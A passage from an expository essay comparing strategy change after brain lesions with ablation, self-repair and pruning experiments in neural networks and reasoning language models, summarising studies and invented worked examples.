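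One of the newer methods uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. A brain region's Shapley value is the average amount by which it improves performance, taken over all combinations of other regions. In the invented example, A raises the score from 10 to 98 if B is missing, and from 95 to 98 if B is present. These gains of 88 and 3 points average 45.5. B raises the score by 85 points if A is missing and by nothing if A is present, for an average of 42.5.

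These are the same figures that the simple map gave for four equal groups. Unlike the simple map's figures, they have the advantage of not depending on how many patients are in each group. But they are still almost equal for A and B. The method can correctly show that both regions can contribute to right answers without showing which of them healthy people use.

No method can make up for patients who are missing from the study. We can describe the example exactly with the formula

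score = 98 − 3a − 85ab,

where a is 1 if A is damaged and 0 if it is not, and b is the same for B. The last term affects only patients who have lost both regions. Without such patients, researchers have no data from which to estimate the 85, so they have to guess or rely on assumptions.

In some of their simulations, Zavaglia and colleagues allowed for compensation by letting a random 10 or 50 per cent of the patients who should have failed score normally. But whether a patient can substitute another strategy depends on whether the regions that strategy uses have survived, not on chance. A simulation of strategy substitution would need to include those regions and give the substitute its own speed and typical errors.

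In *Beyond one-to-one mappings*, Nave, Ng and colleagues (2026) studied 252 people who had surgery for a slow-growing type of brain tumour. They built networks that linked changes on 19 cognitive tests to damage in the cortex and white matter. Some abilities, such as producing words quickly from a given category or letter, were linked to several pathways at once.

But Nave and colleagues built these networks from correlations between two things at a time, such as one test and one pathway. Performance on a test linked to two pathways might depend on both or only one, as in the example where the apparent losses were 44 points each or 45.5 and 42.5. The patients were also awake for part of the operation, and surgeons stopped removing tissue when electrical stimulation at the edge of the cavity disrupted movement, language or thinking. As a result, the study includes few people who lost the tissue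 they most needed.

### Necessary and sufficient regions

*Delineating necessary and sufficient neural systems with functional imaging studies* (Price, Mummery and colleagues, 1999) proposed combining evidence from lesions with brain scans. A region is necessary for a task if people cannot do the task without it, and a set of regions is sufficient if people can do the task with those regions alone. Scans of healthy people can show activity in regions that the task does not need, while a lesion that causes a deficit identifies a necessary region but not the others that work with it.

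Their example was judging whether things are similar in meaning. In healthy people, this task activates regions in the left temporal, parietal and lower frontal lobes more than judging physical size does. Damage to the temporal and parietal regions impairs people's grasp of meaning, so these regions seem to be necessary. To find out whether the frontal region is necessary too, researchers can scan a patient who has lost it and still makes the judgements correctly. If the patient activates the other normal regions and nothing else, those regions are probably enough for the task.

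This reasoning works only if the patient does the task in the usual way. *Scanning patients with tasks they can perform* attributes extra activity in a patient's scan to either neuronal reorganisation (takeover) or cognitive reorganisation (strategy substitution). To test for a new strategy, researchers can have healthy people use it and see whether the same pattern of activity appears.

For letter-by-letter reading, researchers could scan healthy people while showing them one letter of a word at a time. If their brain activity resembled that of CZ, whose right hemisphere seemed to identify letters, her unusual scan could result from her strategy. If it did not, other tissue in her brain might have taken over some of the steps. The comparison would still be imperfect, because healthy people would lack CZ's months of practice and their intact visual word form area might stay active.

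A change of strategy also makes it unclear what "necessary" means. In the invented example, a patient who has lost region A gets 95 per cent of the answers right using region B, and a patient who has lost B gets 98 per cent right using A. Either region is sufficient for accurate answers, so neither is necessary, a situation known as degeneracy.

The answer changes if the definition of the task includes speed. Patients who have lost A need 5 seconds per answer, so they would fail a test that allowed only 2, whereas patients who have lost only B would pass. A is therefore necessary for answering within 2 seconds, and B is not.

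## How a network with fixed weights can change strategy

A patient who reads better a year after a stroke may have changed strategy, learned from practice or recovered some of the old process. These explanations are hard to separate in a living brain but easier to separate in an artificial network. Training a network adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. If an experimenter damages a trained network and then keeps the weights fixed, the network cannot learn, so any compensation has to come from abilities it already had.

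In a single forward pass, signals go through a network's layers once and in order. After damage, the surviving parts can contribute more or less than before, but they cannot add a step. If the network can read its own output or act, for example by looking at a word again, it can take extra steps and so reach the right answer by a longer method.

### A reading network that can look twice

Plaut's network shows how a network can change strategy while its weights stay fixed, because it can fixate a word again when it has trouble reading it. Plaut trained it to pronounce 2,998 one-syllable English words. Its input units represent letters at ten positions, one of which is the point of fixation, and it starts with the word's first letter at that point.

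The network produces one sound at a time. For "bay", it first activates the unit for the sound "b" and marks where the next group of letters, "ay", begins. Then it activates the unit for the vowel and signals that it has finished. An output is clear if one sound unit's activity is above 0.7 and all the others are below 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every output is clear, the network reads the word without moving its fixation. If not, it moves its fixation to the letters that produced the unclear output and continues from there.

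Refixating helps because the network has had the most practice with letters at the point of fixation. Early in training, it failed constantly and so refixated constantly. It learned only later to pronounce letters further to the right without refixating.

To imitate the poor letter perception of patients with pure alexia, Plaut added random noise to the letter inputs, without any retraining.

| | Before damage | With noisy letters |
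|---|---|---|
| Words read correctly | 99.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixations per word | 1.32 | 2.20 |
| Extra fixations per letter | 0.18 | 0.49 |

The damaged network needed 2.00 fixations for a four-letter word and 2.97 for a six-letter word. It also needed more fixations for rare words than for common ones, and this difference was larger for long words, as it is in patients.

Before the damage, 77 per cent of the words the network read correctly took a single look. If it now reads any of these words in two or three looks, its sequence of steps has changed without any change in its weights. This is strategy substitution, even though the network could already take more than one look before the damage.

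Plaut acknowledges that the network's length effect is much smaller than that of most patients. In the German eye-tracking study, patients made about four times as many fixations as healthy readers. The network also moves its fixation only to the right, whereas the patient FH often looked back. Plaut himself wrote the rule for when the network looks again, so the simulation shows that damage can make a system switch to a longer method without any learning, but it does not show how a brain would come to have such a rule.

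### Retraining after damage

Other modellers let a damaged network keep learning. In one simulation, the network read each word in a single pass and could not look again. Removing 60 per cent of the units between its letters and sounds left it reading fewer than one word in ten. After 90 more rounds of training, it read about 80 per cent or more of most kinds of test words, though it still did much worse on rare words with irregular spellings.

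This network took no more steps than before, but its weights had changed, so the surviving units no longer did what they used to. This change violates the transparency assumption, whereas Plaut's noise did not.

Retraining also produced a misleading deficit. Right after the damage, the network read every kind of word badly. After retraining, its errors were concentrated in rare irregular words, which it often pronounced as if they were regular, much as some patients read "sew" as "sue". A researcher who tested only the retrained network might have concluded that the lesion had destroyed a special store for irregular words, but the network had no such store.

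A patient can relearn and take extra steps at the same time, but a language model with frozen weights can only take extra steps. This makes the model a cleaner case for studying strategy, provided it is allowed to write more than one token.

### One pass and many

In one forward pass, each layer reads only from the layer below. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) points out that information can therefore travel at most L steps in a network with L layers. A model that writes T tokens runs T passes in sequence, and each pass can use the tokens written so far. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes this as sending signals from deep layers back to shallow ones.

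If an experimenter ablates layer 10 of a 30-layer model, layers 1 to 9 have already run, so only the later layers can respond to the damage in that pass. Once the model has written a token, the next pass starts again at layer 1 with that token in its input, so the early layers can also respond to the consequences of the damage.

There is a mathematical proof that writing intermediate steps can make a difference. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a theorem about tasks that require L lookups in a row, each using the result of the one before. A network with L layers cannot do such a task if

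H × d × p ≤ n^(1/16^L),

where H is the number of attention heads, d the size of each head, p the numerical precision and n the length of the prompt. (Attention heads are the components that bring in information from earlier tokens.) Writing down the intermediate results makes the task far easier.

However, the theorem has little bearing on models of practical size. If H × d × p is 10,000, it guarantees failure only for prompts of at least 10^64 tokens, even in a one-layer network. Experiments are more informative. *Ceiling of a Task* reports that without their chain of thought, open-weight reasoning models fell back to baseline accuracy on a problem that has to be worked through in sequence.

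Some networks run the same layers several times before they output a token, so the number of tokens does not equal the number of passes through the layers. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) treats this looping as another way to add sequential steps.

### How researchers measure self-repair

Language models compensate for damage within a single forward pass, which researchers call self-repair. To measure it, they use logits, the scores the model gives to each possible next token. Each component adds its output to a running total from which the model computes the logits. A component's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the correct token's logit.

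*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the actual change in score after a head is ablated minus the expected change. Ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 should lower the score by 0.5 if nothing else changes. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with seven billion weights as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport an athlete plays. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often added more to the right answer than before. They named the effect after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

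They also found late layers that normally lower the score of the model's top-ranked token. These layers lowered it less when the ablation had already reduced that score. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

This model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused self-repair. McGrath and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may sometimes break components by accident and so favor networks that still work when this happens, though they call this conjecture.

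Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in several models, using ordinary text instead of a narrow set of facts. Self-repair was common in the later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's score even rose after the ablation.

### Repair without a repairer

Some of this repair comes from rescaling. Before computing the scores, the model divides its running total by a number that reflects the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything that remains. Suppose the right token has a score of 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5 of it, and rescaling raises the remainder by 2 per cent. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02, or 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling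 may explain up to about 30 per cent of self-repair, but they regard the figure as rough.

Another part of self-repair comes from components that offset each other. If one component adds 1 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, their net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the first also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3 and the measured self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of neurons that do this, and the neurons differed between prompts.

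### Backups or brakes?

The best-studied example of self-repair is GPT-2 Small completing sentences such as "Anna and Paul went to the park, and Paul gave the ball to". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy "Anna" to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three, and the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups' outputs at their values from before the removal, the lead shrank by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had made up for part of the loss.

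Gong and colleagues describe these backups as dormant components that the ablation wakes up. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried much of the answer. Instead of deleting this signal, they turned it down by degrees and then reversed it. If λ is the strength of the signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), the contribution of a later component was roughly

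contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" and γ are fixed for that component, apart from a difference in "own" between true and false statements. A negative γ means that the component works against the signal even in the undamaged model.

If a component activated only when the signal disappeared, its response should stay flat as the signal weakened, then jump when the signal was gone. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 instead changed linearly with the signal's strength, 52 of them with a negative slope. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the results at two intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test showed the same linear pattern, and all seven opposed the signal.

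This is good evidence that much self-repair is the release of a brake. But it comes mainly from one true-or-false task with a one-token answer, so it does not rule out dormant backups. The results of Gong and colleagues do not settle the question either. Their backups already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, and although they responded more as more name movers were removed, a brake could also produce that increase.

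In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured each kind of repair separately on the same sort of sentence. When they removed ten heads from a larger version of GPT-2, the rest of the model restored 0.97 of the lost lead. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, other components for 0.51, and rescaling for most of the rest.

They then compared six models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data. The table shows how much of the right name's lead the ablated heads had supplied, how much the lead fell after ablation, and how much it fell when the researchers also prevented the main compensating heads from changing their output. A negative fall means the lead grew.

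| Weights in the model | Supplied by ablated heads | Actual fall | Fall without compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models compensated for the whole loss, while the three larger ones were left with more than half of it. The same kind of ablation could therefore make these heads look unnecessary in a small model and important in a large one. Compensation still helped the larger models, which did much worse without it. These results come from one simple task, and self-repair may change with model size differently on other tasks.

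Self-repair also occurs outside language models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found it in a vision model, where it depended on what the removed part had computed as well as on the size of the disturbance. But *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found that a model for tabular data typically did not recover from damage to its early layers.

### Why self-repair is not a change of strategy

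A change of strategy requires different steps, but in the known cases of self-repair, the steps stay the same or one of them weakens.

The backup name movers come closest to a substitute, but they seem to do the same job as the heads they replace. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads also copy names in ordinary text when nothing is damaged, and that they copy names when given the input that the main name movers normally receive. After damage, the model still finds the right name and copies it to the output, but it uses different heads. In a patient, this would be takeover.

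One possible explanation, from Rushing and Nanda, is that many layers may each improve on the current guess, so if one head fails to do a job, a later head does it. They also note evidence against this idea, including that some basic types of head do not seem to be repaired at all.

Rescaling and the release of a brake do not count as takeover, because no other component does the work of the missing one. The nearest equivalent in a patient would be a muscle that moves the arm more easily because the opposing muscle has relaxed.

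One possible exception is a network that runs two methods side by side in the same pass, with one normally deciding the answer. If damage removed that method and the other then decided the answer, the result would depend on different steps, which would be a change of strategy by the same definition. Kosslyn and Intriligator proposed something similar for their patient RV, whose slower spatial process may have begun to finish first. A measurement of self-repair could not detect such a change in a network, because it records how much of the score came back and not which method brought it back. The second method would have to fit into the same pass and already be running, since the network cannot start it afterwards.

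### What could set off the extra steps

A model that writes out its reasoning has an opportunity to change strategy without changing its weights. For example, it could add up six sevens instead of recalling the product of 6 and 7, as long as it could still add.

A language model would also need something to make it start adding. Plaut's network looks again because Plaut programmed it to do so whenever an output is unclear, but an ordinary language model has no such rule. It might start adding because the damage has made it less likely to answer directly than to work the answer out in steps, or because it reads back a wrong answer and corrects it. It might also write a wrong answer, such as 41, and stop without adding.

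Extra passes can't compensate for every kind of damage, because an ablation usually stays in place for all of them. In Plaut's network, the letters remained noisy on every pass, and the network still misread one word in ten. If a reasoning model needs the ablated component for adding as well as for recalling products, it could write a much longer answer and still get it wrong.

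## What damaged reasoning models do

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. These models are expensive to run, so engineers often prune them, permanently removing some of their weights, neurons or layers. Pruning is therefore a kind of lesion. Researchers who study it often record how much the damaged model writes as well as how often it is right, which makes their results useful for studying strategy change.

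In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long-Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), Jing, Kang and colleagues removed about 23 per cent of the neurons in every layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7.6 billion weights. They kept all its attention heads and did not retrain it before the first tests. The table shows its accuracy and average reasoning length on school word problems (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH-500) and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school pupils.

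| Problems | Correct before | Correct after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 85.7% | 386 | 799 |
| MATH-500 | 92.9% | 89.8% | 3,274 | 3,780 |
| AIME 2024 | 55.8% | 42.3% | 12,781 | 16,497 |
| AIME 2025 | 43.1% | 28.8% | 14,318 | 17,321 |

On the school problems in GSM8K, the damaged model wrote twice as much as the intact one and lost only 1.9 percentage points of accuracy, while on the two AIME contests it lost about 14. The GSM8K result resembles the slow but accurate reading of the patient DH. Anyone who counted only right answers on GSM8K would conclude that the missing neurons hardly matter for school mathematics.

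### Is the extra reasoning a new method?

Jing and colleagues call most of the extra text on easy problems redundant reasoning, meaning text that a shorter correct solution to the same problem omits. They do not think the model found a new method.

They then trained both the intact and the pruned model to prefer short correct solutions. On GSM8K, this shortened the pruned model's reasoning from 799 tokens to 277 and lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points. The intact model's reasoning went from 386 tokens to 141, with a 3.0-point drop in accuracy. If the extra text had been compensating for a lost process, cutting it should have hurt the pruned model much more than the intact one.

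This is not a clean blocking test, because the training changed the weights and may have repaired some of the damage. The pruned model still wrote about twice as much as the intact one, so part of the extra text may have been useful.

The choice of neurons to remove also affected the length. In another version of the model, the researchers replaced about 5 per cent of the neurons on the removal list with neurons that had been more active in long solutions than in short ones. This version was just as accurate on GSM8K but wrote 735 tokens instead of 799, so at least some of the extra text was avoidable.

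The MATH-500 results support the same conclusion. On the half of the problems that normally need the least reasoning, the pruned model wrote about 20 per cent more and lost no accuracy. On the fifth of the problems that need the most, it wrote 16 per cent more and lost 10.5 points of accuracy. The text grew by a similar proportion whether or not accuracy fell, so the extra length looks more like a general effect of the damage than a way of compensating for it. However, the extra steps might be enough to compensate on easy problems but too few on hard ones.

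The best explanation is probably that the damaged model still uses its old process in a weakened form, and needs more words to reach the same answer. However, token counts cannot rule out a new method, because the model might now take several steps to work out some sums that it used to do in one.

The same amount of damage can also have different effects. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Accurately Pruned via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, set half of the weights in the same model to zero. Pruning programs run a model on sample text to estimate which weights matter least. When the sample was ordinary web text, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 93.6 to 74.4 per cent, and the full test took 135 minutes instead of 23. When the sample included the model's own reasoning, accuracy fell only to 90 per cent and the test took 35 minutes. The location of the damage mattered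 as well as its size, as it did for the habit of telling bright from dark in Lashley's rats.

### Failing to stop

Some damaged models write more because they cannot finish. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, removed 50 to 70 per cent of the weights from several reasoning models and let each write up to 16,384 tokens. Their main pruning method, which Lucas and colleagues also used, adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for the missing ones, so the damage was partly offset before the models wrote anything.

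The table shows how the 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model did on harder MATH-500 problems that it had solved before the damage.

| Outcome | 50% of weights removed | 60% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.7% | 77.8% |
| Finished with a wrong answer | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| Never finished | 3.8% | 16.8% |

Accuracy fell by almost 14 points between the two levels of damage, and 13 of those points came from reasoning that never finished. When the model finished, it was right 95.3 per cent of the time at the lower level and 93.5 per cent at the higher one. These percentages may overstate the model's ability, because it was probably more likely to finish the easier problems.

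A model that was only slow would get more answers right if it were allowed more tokens. The researchers raised the limit to 65,536 tokens and tested the model on AIME 2025. With half of its weights removed, it failed to finish 12.5 per cent of its attempts, down from 42.5 per cent, but its accuracy barely changed. At higher levels of damage, raising the limit made little difference even to how often it finished.

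At 60 per cent damage, 41 per cent of the model's unfinished attempts at MATH-500 contained the right answer after a phrase such as "so we get", typically after only about 2,100 tokens. The model then kept writing until it reached the token limit, often repeating itself. It may not have settled on the right answer, since it may also have proposed wrong ones in the same attempt.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the damaged models could still stop at the right point by giving them the intact model's finished reasoning. They measured the probability that each damaged model gave to the marker that ends the reasoning, at the place where the intact model had used it. On AIME problems this probability was 0.998 at 50 per cent damage, 0.957 at 60 per cent and 0.036 at 70 per cent. Moderately damaged models could therefore still respond to a good stopping point, but the more weights they had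 lost, the more often their own reasoning failed to reach one.

The damaged models got caught in loops. The researchers started the models from a point where the intact model's reasoning already contained enough to identify the answer, then checked whether each new paragraph largely repeated an earlier one. A repetitive paragraph was followed by another about 3 per cent of the time in the intact model and about 30 per cent of the time in the damaged models.

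The researchers also compared internal activity between attempts that ended and attempts that looped. When they added the difference to the pruned models' activity during writing, the models finished more often and got more answers right, although the researchers had restored no weights. Some of the ability to solve these problems must therefore have survived, but the models' failure to finish had hidden it. The patient PF's first scores on the false-belief test hid a surviving ability in the same way.

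This fault could make weights that help a model finish look necessary for mathematics, the opposite of the error in the multiplication example, where a needed region looks unnecessary. But failure to stop cannot explain the longer reasoning that Jing and colleagues found on school problems, because even the solutions the pruned model finished had grown from 380 tokens to 751 on average. Both effects probably occurred on AIME problems, since the share of unfinished attempts there rose by 13 percentage points.

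### Removing whole layers

In principle, a network that has lost layers could make up for the missing steps by writing more tokens.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, tested how much damaged models gain from longer reasoning. They removed one to three layers from two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, and allowed them 512 to 8,192 tokens for reasoning. The intact models did better with more tokens. Qwen3-8B kept most of this benefit after losing one layer, but with two or three removed, its scores fell sharply and then levelled off even when it was allowed more tokens. Losing a single layer did serious harm to s1.1-7B.

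The damaged models fell further behind the intact ones as the limit on how much they could write rose, so writing more did not make up for the missing layers. Extra steps do not help much if the damage affects every step.

Loops were common here too. The researchers counted an answer as looping if it contained the same long sequence at least ten times. When they removed one layer from s1.1-7B, chosen by one of their methods, the share of looping answers rose from 30 to 83 per cent.

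Training the damaged models on examples of good reasoning almost eliminated these loops but did not bring back the benefit of longer thinking. The task in one problem was to find the smallest prime number whose square divides n⁴ + 1 for some whole number n, and then the smallest such n. With one layer missing, s1.1-7B found the correct prime, 17, and then wrote over and over that 17 divides 83,521 − 17. After the training, it stopped looping but gave 11 as the prime and 5 as the final answer, which should have been 110.

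The trained model also sounded more careful than it was. On AIME problems, the intact s1.1-7B checked its work about 2.2 times per problem, and losing one layer cut this to 0.9. Training brought the rate back to 2.3 and also restored how often the model revised earlier steps. This did not make longer reasoning helpful again, although the checking could be mistaken for a way of coping with the damage.

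### Arithmetic with and without written steps

The damaged models may still have been able to do arithmetic and lost only the ability to write a long solution. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* by removing one layer at a time from general language models, which can write out steps but are not trained specifically for reasoning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 200 short sums, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and looked only at the first token of its answer, so it could not write out any steps.

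Removing layers near the middle made the model much worse at these sums. Removing roughly the same layers also lowered its scores on GSM8K word problems, even though it could write out its working for those. A model that could compensate for the damage by writing out steps should have failed the short sums but still solved the word problems. More likely, the damage weakened the ordinary arithmetic process, which the model also needed for each written step.

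Repetitive writing cannot explain the failures. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B lost much of their mathematical ability when certain layers were removed, while their text stayed largely fluent. Mistral-7B without its layer 24 tended to ramble after giving a valid answer, but its scores did not drop. These results resemble a double dissociation between arithmetic and orderly writing, though a proper one would require both effects in the same model.

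Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, compared the effects of silencing attention heads with and without written steps. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general model that wrote out steps because its instructions included a worked example. They copied the output of individual heads from runs with written steps into runs without them, then selected about a dozen heads for each question that brought the model's direct answer closest to the answer it gave after writing steps.

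Next they silenced these heads and gave the model 32 problems in three forms: as a bare equation, as a word problem to answer immediately, and as a word problem to answer step by step. The table shows how many it got right in each form.

| Heads silenced | Bare equation | Answer at once | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Selected heads | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Same number of random heads | 11 | 5 | 12 |

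After the damage, the model could no longer solve any of the problems it had been able to solve in steps. If writing had offered a way around the damage, the last column should have shown the smallest loss. The model failed partly because the researchers had looked for heads that carry information from the written steps to the answer. A fairer test of compensation would silence heads that the model uses when it answers without writing steps, and then let it write them.

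The choice of heads also mattered less than it appears to in the table. As a further control, the researchers selected heads by their response to random signals instead of real ones. With those heads silenced, the model solved only six, two and four problems in the three forms. The experiment used 32 problems and one small model, so it provides little evidence about which heads are special.

The wrong answers show different faults. In a problem about tiling a floor, the model wrote "2 feet * 12 feet = 24 feet" again and again and never reached an answer. In another, it mixed the question with the worked example, which was about sharing cookies among friends. Given just 28 − 15, it answered 28. None of these examples looks like a new method. The silenced heads seem to have helped with calculating, keeping to the question and finishing, so a lower score does not show which of these abilities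 the model lost.

### When silencing heads does no harm

Silencing attention heads in larger models sometimes does no obvious harm. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) identified heads that were active in reasoning models but not in the general models from which those were made. They silenced between five and ten of these heads in two DeepSeek models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.6 to 16.6 per cent. In the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose slightly on AIME 2025 and from 40 to 53.3 per cent on AIME 2024.

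Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the largest of these changes amounts to four more right answers. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so the changes are weak evidence that the larger model performs better without these heads.

The larger model's unchanged score also doesn't show that it never used the heads. The score could have stayed the same because self-repair made up for the loss, because the model wrote extra steps, or because it had no use for the heads on these problems. Only writing extra steps would be a change of strategy.

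### Switching the written reasoning off

Park and colleagues also studied Qwen3-8B, which lets users turn its thinking mode on or off. Turning it off does not damage the model but leaves it little room to write out steps. With thinking off, accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 80 to 30 per cent.

With thinking off, the model used many more attention heads. The researchers describe these extra heads as compensating for the missing reasoning. To test their importance, they silenced some of the heads active only in this mode.

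| Test | Thinking on | Thinking off | Thinking off, heads silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 36.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| AMC (an easier mathematics contest) | 89.1% | 67.4% | 61.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 63.1% | 44.9% | 49.4% |
| MATH | 93.8% | 81.4% | 83.6% |

If the additional heads had been compensating, silencing them should have made the model worse, but it did so on only one of the five tests. Silencing them improved the score on each AIME set by just two problems, so the safest conclusion is that the heads did little to raise the score on a single attempt. They may have helped the model try a wider range of solutions, because with up to 64 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the model was slightly more likely to find a correct answer at least once when the heads were intact.

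More active heads may mean only that the task has become harder, as with extra activity in a patient's brain scan. The result shows that different parts of the network are active when the model cannot write out its reasoning, but it does not show that those parts use a different method.

### Returning to the question

The clearest recoveries occur when researchers disturb a model without removing any part of it. In activation steering, they add a signal to the model's internal activity while it writes, usually to push it towards some topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked five models to explain everyday and academic subjects while steering them towards unrelated topics. None was trained specifically as a reasoning model.

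In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability and added a signal associated with body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and, with the signal still on, gave a reasonable explanation of probability, though it included an irrelevant law of optics.

Such recoveries were rare. The model openly started again in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 answers, and its last attempt was better than its first in about half of those, or 3.8 per cent of the total. The four smaller models recovered less than 1 per cent of the time. There were no restarts in 7,892 answers without the added signal, so the restarts were a response to it.

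The model may restart because it detects the foreign signal inside itself or, more simply, because it responds to the off-topic text it has already written. To test this, the researchers had the same model continue the opening of a derailed answer with no signal added. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, against 2 to 3 per cent in the matching test with the signal on. About 95 per cent of these corrections succeeded, compared with about half when the signal was on. The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the signal mostly hinders correction.

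Staying on topic after the restart is harder to explain, because the signal still pushes the model away. The model may stay on topic only because its most recent sentences are on topic. The researchers tested this with 447 recoveries, scoring the relevance of the next stretch of text with the signal still on. The average score was 8.7 with nothing written beforehand, 30.4 after an on-topic passage as long as the model's correction, and 54.5 after the correction itself.

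Recent on-topic text thus accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The other half could come from something inside the model that counteracts the signal, or the wording of a correction might guide the model better than an ordinary passage on the subject. The researchers found 26 internal features that contribute to restarts. Silencing them reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent, while silencing similar features chosen at random did not reduce recoveries.

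Like Plaut's reading network, the model takes extra steps that it did not take before the disturbance, while its weights stay the same. But after restarting, it seems to explain probability much as it normally would. The restart is a new step that lets the old process run again, so this is a change of strategy only in a limited sense.

Restarting is also easier to learn than recovering. When McKenzie and colleagues trained a smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but its corrections were no more likely to succeed. Like the retrained s1.1-7B, which did extra checking, the model imitated a coping strategy without benefiting from it.

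### Similar output, different causes

Researchers also damage language models to see whether their output then resembles the speech of people with aphasia. If a damaged model started to leave out small grammatical words, as many people with Broca's aphasia do, the resemblance would be a reason to look for a common cause. But the model might have lost its knowledge of grammar, while the person might still know the missing words and leave them out because speaking takes so much effort. The errors of the retrained reading network were misleading in a similar way, because they suggested that it had a store of words when it had never had one.

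Correct output is no easier to interpret. A damaged model that writes down six sevens and adds them up may be adding, or it may have recalled 42 in its first forward pass and written out a sum it didn't use. Its explanation cannot settle which happened. Dura and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which misleading cues swayed models' answers and the models gave plausible explanations that never mentioned the cues. They also cite an argument that a chain of thought can faithfully reflect how a model reached its answer without mentioning every influence on that answer.

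In this respect, the written steps are like Schneider's tracing movements, which were easy to see but, according to Bay, did not match the letters. With a damaged model, researchers can edit the steps and see whether the answer changes.

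## Testing whether a reasoning model has changed route

To block a suspected substitute strategy in a reasoning model, the obvious thing to stop is writing, because a model that has to answer at once cannot carry out extra steps on the page. An experimenter could give the same questions to the intact model and the ablated model under three conditions. With no reasoning, the model has to answer immediately. With copied reasoning, it receives a chain of thought that the intact model wrote and only has to state the answer. With its own reasoning, it writes a chain of thought first. The scores in this table are invented:

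| | No reasoning | Copied reasoning | Own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Ablated model | 30% | 88% | 85% |
| Points lost | 30 | 2 | 5 |

The ablation lowers the model's score by 30 points when the model cannot write and by 5 when it writes its own reasoning, so writing appears to recover 25 points.

Even if the recovery is real, the model may not have changed strategy. The intact model also gains from writing, so it may already have added up sevens whenever it had room. The ablated model may still be using that method, which never needed the missing component. In that case the written method is a spared function. The strategy has changed only if the ablated model takes steps that the intact model did not take on the same questions, and its answers depend on those steps.

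The experimenter also has to make sure that the model doesn't reason when it is not supposed to. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that in earlier work, models told to stop reasoning kept reasoning in the answer. The remedy was to ask for the final answer in a box and type the start of the box for the model. Without this precaution, an ablated model could reason for a few steps in its answer and look less damaged than it is.

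### Ceilings and floors

An ablated model can be damaged and still score well. Suppose 85 of every 100 questions are so easy with written steps that both the intact and the ablated model solve them. The ablated model will then score at least 85 per cent, however badly it does on the other 15.

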